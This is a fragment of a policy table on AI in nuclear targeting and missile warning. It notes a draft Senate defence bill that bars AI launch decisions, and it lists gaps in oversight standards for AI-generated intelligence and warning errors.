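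| Draft, apparently not yet law | Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Realistic tests, plus records of failures | No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | AI in nuclear targeting and warning |
| Gap | Checking AI-generated intelligence | No common standard | No common standard | Who must confirm a claim, and against what |
| Gap | Errors in AI missile warning | No public limits | No public rule on which evidence officers must see | Whether an independent body must review the whole chain |
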